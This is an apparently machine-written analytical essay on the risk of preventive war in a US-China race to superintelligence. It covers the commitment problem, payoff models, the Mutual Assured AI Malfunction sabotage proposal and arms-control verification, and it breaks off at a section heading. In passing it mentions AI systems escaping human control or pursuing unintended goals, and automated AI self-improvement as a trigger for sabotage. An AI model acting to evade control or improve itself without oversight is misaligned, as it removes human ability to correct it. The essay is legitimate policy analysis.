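# Mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as alternatives to preventive threats in the race to superintelligence

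## Why a race to superintelligence could lead to a preventive attack

Mutual restraint, assurance and resilience are ways to keep rival states, mainly the United States and China, from going to war over advanced artificial intelligence. If leaders in one country believed that the other was about to build an AI system powerful enough to settle the rivalry for good, they might attack while an attack could still make a difference. Some strategists would manage that danger with threats, chiefly to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Others propose that the two countries limit what they build, give each other assurances that can be believed or checked, and make their data centres and societies harder to cripple.

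Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the literature instead discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most such tasks at least as well as capable humans, and treats superintelligence as a stage that might follow soon after. The risk of war depends less on which label fits a system than on whether the system would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way against all others and to keep that position indefinitely. Nick Bostrom defines this advantage as enough for "complete world domination", and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) follows him on this point.

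The usual explanation of how AI could give one side a military advantage starts with the automation of AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a scenario in which one side automates its AI research and each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, so that a small lead becomes a large one. The leader uses that lead to interfere with its rivals' projects and to build an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage, perhaps with weapons nobody else has thought of. Each step is open to doubt, but a rival's leaders could fear this outcome without being sure it would happen.

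In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but doubt that the race between the two countries is as mutual as the statements suggest. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States, which says it is winning the race, could provoke China into joining it. They see three dangers in such a race: the rival might reach superintelligence first, the race might trigger a war, and humanity might lose control of the systems.

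A war over the race to superintelligence would most likely begin with a preventive attack, such as bombing a half-built data centre to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, such as bombing missiles as their crews prepare to launch them, answers a strike that the attacker believes to be imminent. Writers on AI often call both kinds of attack "pre-emptive", which obscures the fact that a preventive attacker need not think its rival currently plans to attack.

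AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) describes how Chinese planners might reason if an American project seemed close to success. They could accept permanent subordination or try to stop the project. They might try cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres, chip factories and research facilities, which would fall short of all-out nuclear war, and hope to stay below the threshold at which Washington would retaliate with its strategic nuclear forces. The project would be hard to protect through secrecy because its electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal it.

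### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason he gave was that each side has private information about its own strength, which it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Another was the commitment problem, in which a deal exists that both sides would prefer to war, but one side will later be strong enough to break it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several kinds of war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

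Suppose, purely for illustration, that states A and B divide something worth 100 in each of eleven periods, or 1,100 in all. If they go to war, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. Today A would win with probability 0.5, so its expected payoff from fighting now is 0.5 × 1,100 − 10 = 540.

But B is about to grow stronger. From the second period on, A would have only a 0.1 probability of winning a war. With 1,000 still to divide, B could then expect 0.9 × 1,000 − 10 = 890 from a war, so it would refuse to settle for less, leaving A at most 110. Even if B gives A all of today's 100, peace is worth at most 210 to A. So A attacks, unless B can credibly promise it at least 440 later.

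B would gladly make that promise. An even split would give each side 550, while war today is worth only 540 to each because the fighting destroys 20 of the 1,100. But once B has grown strong, it can offer A only 110. A knows this in advance, so it can't rely on getting an even split, even though neither side has lied or miscalculated.

A's prospects do not have to collapse for it to choose war. With everything else as before, any fall in its later chance of winning to below 0.43 makes war better than the best peace B would offer. But war does A very little harm in this example. If attacking today caused A losses of more than 340 instead of 10, A would accept its 210 and keep the peace. A nuclear-armed victim can inflict losses on that scale, which is why so much of the debate is about whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation.

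Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if a state will not or cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. By definition, nobody can punish a state with a decisive advantage for breaking a promise, so any promise about how it will use that advantage needs something other than the threat of punishment to back it.

The shift in power does not have to be real to prompt a preventive attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, whatever its actual state. These expectations are hard to correct because inspectors cannot count AI capability as they can planes and missiles, and, as Rendall and colleagues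 note, tests of it are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win, or each conclude that it was about to lose.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that if the danger lies in a long period of ambiguity, a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow and murky one. Miles Brundage answers that speed makes companies and governments cut corners, and that leaders who thought their deterrent was about to fail might feel an "imperative to strike first". Kreps's remedy also requires both speed and transparency, and competitors have fewer reasons to be transparent than to move fast.

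### When restraint is possible

Whether two states can agree to hold back depends on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, sometimes called a coordination game or a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

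Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out the exact line between the two. In their model two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The country that reaches AGI first receives F and the other receives S. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first; if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse, loss of control or a crisis between the powers. The gain from accelerating alone, before counting the shared cost, is then

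g = (0.5 − x)(F − S).

If g is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than g, it is an assurance game. Suppose, again for illustration, that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has one chance in four of being first. Then g is 20, and one country's payoffs look like this:

| Shared cost | Its own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
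|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (prisoner's dilemma) | Hold back | 60 | 30 |
| 10 (prisoner's dilemma) | Race | 70 | 50 |
| 30 (assurance game) | Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| 30 (assurance game) | Race | 50 | 30 |

With a shared cost of 10, racing gives a party a higher payoff whatever its rival does. With a shared cost of 30, a party does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does better to race if its rival races. Mutual racing therefore remains a stable outcome even at the higher shared cost, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement.

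With the same payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is at least g/c. This threshold is two in three in the table's assurance game, and it would fall to two in five if the shared cost rose to 50.

This bears on the argument of Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, on which the AI Frontiers essay draws. They hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the assumption that motivates it, a decisive military advantage for the winner, also makes it extremely dangerous for everyone. The essay adds that the worse the consequences of racing are, the more imperfection in verification states will tolerate. The algebra agrees, so far as it goes. But a decisive advantage also enlarges the prize. If coming first is worth 200 instead of 100, g rises to 45, and with a shared cost of 30 the assurance game turns back into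 a prisoner's dilemma. A belief in decisive advantage favours restraint only if it raises the fear of a shared catastrophe by more than it raises the temptation to win, and here the two governments' beliefs may well differ. (The model gives both countries the same beliefs and the same payoffs, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge.)

Time complicates matters further. In textbook theory, players who meet again and again with no known last round can keep up cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects. AGI breaks that pattern because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore let it arrive by chance: in each round there is a probability p that it does not appear, and the countries collect ordinary returns on their AI investments in the meantime. When each country fixes its strategy at the outset, mutual restraint is stable if

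((1 − p)/p) × (g − c) < r − t,

where r is the return per round when both hold back and t is the return from racing alone. Take a case in which the gain from racing exceeds the shared cost by 10. While AGI has one chance in ten of arriving in each round, restraint has to pay only about 1.1 more per round than racing. At even odds it has to pay 10 more, and at nine chances in ten, 90 more. An agreement that rests on the ordinary benefits of going slowly could thus hold for years and come apart near the finish, when it matters most.

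None of these models includes the option to attack. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds hostile action. In its simplest model, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might yield, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is the bleakest, because repetition usually helps sustain cooperation in textbook models.

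Root finds conditions that could support cooperation on nonproliferation only when he includes cumulative risks that fall on both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. This matches the simpler model, where a large enough shared loss changes the game. The hope for cooperation is fragile because each government must believe in the danger and know that the other does too.

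### How likely is an attack?

Estimates of how likely a preventive attack is vary widely. At the high end, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the effort. They built a deterrence strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on that expectation.

At the other end, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they set out the variables that shape preventive pressure and applied them to three scenarios. They also found that a state would be relatively more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This finding fits the commitment problem, although most discussion casts the laggard as the attacker.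 A country that has AGI and expects its rival to have it next year is in A's position, because its advantage is about to shrink and it may never again have such good means of attack.

Their low estimate depends on what leaders believe. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discussed a version of the study in which the odds of attack are highest when leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Clark saw a dilemma for people who advise governments, because keeping officials uninformed about powerful AI seems indefensible, but persuading them of its power could make war more likely. A president who says that whoever wins AI wins seems to have already moved some way towards the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash associate with higher risk.

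Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes the same point in a more reassuring way. Militaries adapt to each other, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could easily win, and great powers have always found decisive victory hard to achieve. Preventive war over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers accept this, but much depends on whether they do.

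### Could AI cancel nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that AI could give a state a decisive advantage. A state with a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate, can destroy an invader's cities without defeating its army. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is minuscule beside America's or China's but whose weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, even enormous growth driven by AI would not let a richer country conquer a poorer, nuclear-armed one.

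To undo that, Fearon argues, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chances of success. The defender could add decoys and move its forces at random. Cyberattacks on the command system might paralyse it only for a time, and isolating it more strictly from outside networks would make such attacks harder.

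Fearon thinks missile defence is even less promising. An opponent could turn to hypersonic missiles, whose paths can change unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Fearon makes an exception for an AI capable of something like mass mind control, but adds that nuclear weapons might then be a comparatively minor concern.

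Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, have similar doubts. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, they said that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others. Pimpale (2026) disagrees with their doubts in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He points out that military planners have long studied strikes meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces, and that a large enough lead in AI could make such a strike feasible again. Such a war might start and end within hours.

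Fearon seems to have the stronger argument on the physical question, at least for large and well-hidden arsenals. But his argument depends on countries having time to respond, because countermeasures need factories, budgets and crews. He accepts that AI might weaken a country's deterrent under its current force posture, that the effort to restore it could bring a dangerous arms race, and that each side's fear of the other's first strike could raise the risk of war in a crisis. He expects similar delays to slow the attacker, since even a brilliant weapon design has to go through production and many small decisions before an army can use it. If AI research accelerates as suddenly as some expect, much would depend on which side's delays were longer. Rendall and colleagues add that spies might steal the leader's advances and make any advantage short-lived.

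If Fearon is right, and leaders in Beijing and Washington know it, there is less pressure to attack. The survival of the state that is behind is not at stake, so it has less to prevent, and attacking a nuclear power would still be ruinous. But leaders may not know this, and a government that wrongly believed its deterrent would last only another year would face the same pressure to attack as one that was right.

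*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr's essay for RAND, proposes changing that arithmetic through restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war. Restraint is choosing not to build, deploy or use a capability that threatens a rival's survival, so that the balance of power never shifts far enough to make waiting intolerable. Assurance is giving a rival reason to believe that it will not be harmed if it holds back, which B's promise of 440 failed to do. Resilience is the ability of AI infrastructure, or of a society, to keep working through an attack or accident, which reduces what an attacker can hope to gain.

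## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: keeping rivals back by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance because it would threaten their survival. The rival could use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

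*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to take increasingly drastic measures. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Hackers or blackmailed insiders might then secretly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on data centres would be a further escalation, though the paper suggests they would probably be unnecessary, and threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI would go further still.

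Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this situation already exists, but that states need to make it safer. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose that states tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go, and avoid fortifying their own AI development in ways that might alarm a rival. Over time, states would add inspections and other verification. The original strategy also calls for data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and for better ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

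Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The other two are nonproliferation, which would keep advanced chips and the trained parameters of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which would use AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Nonproliferation and deterrence conflict, because AI companies would need security good enough to stop terrorists but not good enough to stop a rival superpower. In the IAPS essay on deterrence, Oscar Delaney writes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might therefore advise AI companies against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and sabotage it with cyberattacks instead of missiles.

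Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium, under which the major powers would halt AI development immediately or when tests revealed dangerous capabilities. Armed forces want some of those capabilities, such as hacking, so a test that revealed them might encourage a government to continue. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on with its own. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals would not accept a halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce an agreement and as a reason to sign one.

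### Three claims behind the strategy

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his probability for each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's probability, if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
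| China responds with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25% for the whole chain, so an objection to any one claim weakens the forecast a good deal. If the chance that China would mount effective attacks were 30% instead of 60%, for example, the total would fall to about 13%. The claims also depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

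This calculation concerns only whether sabotage and the threat of it would slow AI down. Whether anyone should want that depends, Delaney thinks, on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one dominated by the United States.

### Can rivals see enough?

A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows the project exists and roughly how far along it is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies could reliably find this out. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent much less on its R1 model than American companies spent on their leading models.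 When it released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

Arnold sees other difficulties. A breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it, and they would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. A government might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is. Spying on a rival's progress could also raise tensions, because the same spies could steal the secrets needed to overtake that rival.

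If China missed an American breakthrough, it would not see its own loss of power coming, and Delaney's first claim would fail. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they may not recognise the danger even if their spies do well. False alarms are another problem. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and mistaking it for a bid for superintelligence. The theory predicts that they would then sabotage the project, even though it threatened nobody.

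Even a good intelligence service could raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large AI projects were real bids, and the service flagged 90% of those and 10% of the harmless projects. It would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two alarms in three would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say inspections and transparency would help, and the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept them. They also think most AI companies' security is so lax that a capable state can already find out a great deal. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report with a similar finding about new American data centres. The report's writers had circulated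 it inside the Trump White House. Arnold thinks American spies would have a harder time in Chinese laboratories, although Chinese companies publish many of their models.

China may be able to see American projects better than the United States can see Chinese ones. Visibility would be poor without MAIM too, but a bad guess does more damage when a government has committed to acting on its guesses.

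### When would a state strike?

Even with perfect intelligence, a government would not know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. The leading country could keep each step too small to justify an attack. This is an objection to the claim that China would act, since its leaders could always find a reason to wait longer.

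Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a line, an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs entirely without human researchers. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival set a huge fleet of AI systems to work designing their own successors. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that such a process might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that better monitoring would let states enforce earlier limits.

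The line is less sharp than it sounds, because the share of research that AI systems do could rise gradually from half to nearly all, with no obvious point at which humans stop mattering. From outside, a data centre running automated research might also look much like one serving customers.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are more careful because they don't know exactly what would get them shot down.

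But in both examples the party that must be careful knows it is doing something hostile to another country. A company that trains an AI model at home is doing what most governments regard as normal business, so its government may not realise that a rival is close to attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja say that mild, early sabotage could serve as the warning if talks failed. This is hard to reconcile with their view that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible. If a training run failed mysteriously, Washington could hardly take this as a warning from Beijing unless it knew that Beijing had caused it.

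### Could sabotage work, and would it deter anyone?

RAND's reply to the strategy, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), came out in the same month as the strategy. Looking back on that reply in February 2026, Mazarr wrote that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or put its most important projects underground. If they are right, a Chinese attack might not cause the six-month delay that Delaney's second claim requires.

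Hendrycks and Khoja argued in September 2025 that AI development was easy to disrupt. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily bury them. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The two sides may partly be talking about different tasks. Crippling a whole country's AI industry could well require hitting hundreds of targets, while stopping one training run might take a single successful cyberattack. But the developer could restart the run at another site if it had one. As companies build more large data centres, and if they learn to spread training across them, causing a lasting delay would require something closer to the campaign that Mazarr thinks impossible.

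China might also be afraid to carry out an attack even if it could. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on the United States would be riskier still, and Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

Rehman and colleagues also questioned the claim that the United States would back down, because even a believable threat might not make a state stop. A state that halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, whereas if it keeps racing it has some chance of finishing first. The threat can therefore work only if the state would lose more than the programme in an attack, or could keep something valuable by complying.

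Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should threaten sabotage only against especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A country that avoided those methods could continue with other AI development, so it would lose less by complying than by being attacked. One that insisted on racing would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research and show others that it was determined to dominate them. This is a good answer, but it works only if states can clearly tell which methods are permitted.

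Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down because most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. Washington could stop more easily if Beijing agreed to limit its own programme. But American leaders might see any concession as weakness, or might not believe the threat, since many of China's past "final warnings" came to nothing.

### The hair trigger

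Mazarr considers instability the worst fault of MAIM. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with something close to paranoia, and the RAND reply warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Timing makes instability more likely, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. The rival would therefore have to strike early, when it had the least evidence. Knowing that, the leading state would have good reason to hurry and to hide its work. Arnold adds that it might even attack first to prevent the sabotage.

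Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They think escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do nothing to cooperate, and they expect some countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, to consider preventive war. MAIM, they argue, would at least give such states smaller steps to take first and a way to explain their objections. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND writers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". They consider sabotage self-defence and think the description better fits a bid for total dominance.

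They are right that the temptation to attack does not depend on anyone adopting MAIM, because it follows from the commitment problem. But that doesn't show that threatening sabotage would reduce the temptation. Inspections, better verification and talks about dangerous projects could all help without such a threat. Under MAIM, each country also prepares to sabotage the other and leaves its own data centres open to attack.

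Hendrycks and Khoja think states would not rush to accept inspections without this kind of pressure. They may be right, but a threatened government could also hide and fortify its data centres. Under MAIM, heavy fortification counts as a provocation, whereas Mazarr's proposal would encourage it to make attacks less worthwhile.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAD worked, so far as it did, because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Striking first was suicidal, and a leader who received an ambiguous warning could wait and still be able to retaliate. Under MAIM, states threaten to strike first, before a rival's project succeeds, and waiting may mean losing the chance. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD.

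Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made MAD work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and the victim's own weapons will probably survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons are also hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all of this. They think MAIM clearly lacks an unmistakable line, good visibility, clear attribution and a shared understanding of the rules, and it may lack the other three.

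In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the original comparison was only a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM does not need forces that survive an attack, because it does not rely on retaliation. They think a closer parallel is America's effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. This answers several items on the list, but it also means that decades without nuclear war are no evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. The Iranian parallel is not very reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

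### Preventive attack as a policy option in 2026

The September 2025 essay appears to be the latest full defence of MAIM by any of its three original authors. In February 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that either government expected a sudden, decisive shift in power. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely would matter as much as having the best model.

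The idea of a preventive attack drew attention again in August, this time with China as the target. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise on how and when it might block a Chinese AGI project. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing. RAND already runs exercises on related crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which someone playing the national security adviser leads participants through an emergency involving advanced AI.

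TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, makes the CNAS proposal sound more aggressive than it was. In the passages TechRadar quotes, Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and says that bombing "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he wants Washington to work out what intelligence would justify each increasingly aggressive step. That is sensible, because much of the case against MAIM concerns the risk of bad intelligence. TechRadar also cites Iranian missile strikes on Amazon data centres as evidence that bombing can work, but knocking computing services offline is much easier than stopping a large country from developing AGI.

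The CNAS report also gives reasons to doubt that an attack would be worth the risk. It says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. It also says that AGI is not yet the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. If American leaders accepted these points, they would have less reason to fear a Chinese breakthrough, and Delaney's first claim would be weaker with the roles reversed.

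Chinese state media reacted angrily to the report's open discussion of military strikes on Chinese data centres. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in Global Times, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that such ideas might enter official policy. Hendrycks and Khoja had predicted that sabotage would become more acceptable once national security experts understood the stakes, but the Global Times reaction gives little sign of that so far.

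## What made earlier arms control hold or fail

Nearly everyone in the dispute over sabotage, including those who advocate it, wants rivals to be able to check on each other's AI projects. Governments have tried to do this with weapons for a century and have usually failed to agree on how. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents this failure as a puzzle like the one Fearon posed about war. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should often be able to agree on a limit that leaves their relative strength unchanged and saves them both money. The obvious obstacle is fear of secret cheating, but a state that meant to comply could remove that fear by giving the other side's inspectors unrestricted access, and states very rarely do.

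### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman think states refuse inspections because inspectors would learn too much. People who search a military base for banned missiles also learn what else is there and how to attack it. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep to the agreement.

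Their model has one state that might secretly build a weapon and another that watches for signs of it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement saves the two of them 100 in arms spending and fighting, and that the watching state hands all of this over as a reward for compliance. A secret programme costs 5 a month and has a 10% chance of success each month, and the finished weapon would be worth 500. A month of cheating then brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 500 − 5 = 45. The cheat loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because the weapon is then plain to see, or if the other state detects the unfinished work. If the monthly chance of detecting unfinished work is d, the expected loss is

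(0.1 + 0.9d) × 100.

Cheating stops paying once d reaches about 0.39. For a weapon worth 800, d would have to reach about 0.72.

Spies and satellites can sometimes provide that much detection. Otherwise the state has to admit inspectors, and the danger of revealing too much to them limits how high d can go. If inspections that pushed d above 0.6 would also make an attack worthwhile, the two states could agree to ban the weapon worth 500 but not the one worth 800. Without that limit, the model implies that they could always agree, however tempting the weapon, because perfect inspection would leave the watching state at least as able to respond as it would be with no agreement.

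Inspection can therefore ease the commitment problem behind preventive war, because it lets a state that could arm credibly promise not to. But it creates another commitment problem, since the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors learn.

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea against archives and histories from three arms races, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. American officials concluded that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, but captured recordings show that he and his advisers worried about his safety. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was helping his domestic enemies, and the office that had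 hidden the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Iraq was invaded partly because it could not prove it had suspended the programmes without endangering Saddam.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so newspapers and spies could check compliance. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers much faster, and only inspectors could have monitored them. Britain refused inspection because it would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister described the country's low stocks of war material.

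### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe then studied why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues builds on their 2023 research, which explains much of the difference with two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether makers develop the two versions differently, where their owners put them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

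A state needs closer inspection to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, the same inspection reveals more about the inspected country. For instance, a visit to a drone factory might reveal how other drones work and how many the country could build in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study has 29 cases.

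| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases: satellites before 1970 and long-range rockets after it. Treaties limited both. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. States limited many of them, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States limited some of them, at times with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biological weapons have a treaty, and it has no inspectors. |

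Space technology is useful evidence because it moved into the "dead zone", where arms control tends to fail, while the same two superpowers were negotiating. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials were confident that their own intelligence would detect any. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans refused. Talks on banning such weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, although the two governments reached agreements on missiles in the same period.

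Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves, so the classification still depends on their judgement, and governments may have had other reasons for failing to agree. The two explanations also differ over why the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964 but succeeded in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites in 1964, but were easier to tell apart by the early 1970s, when most of the missiles were in underground silos and space rockets still stood on open pads. Both changes probably helped. The difference matters for AI because governments might have to wait for better sensors but could choose now to make military systems look different from civilian ones.

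### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

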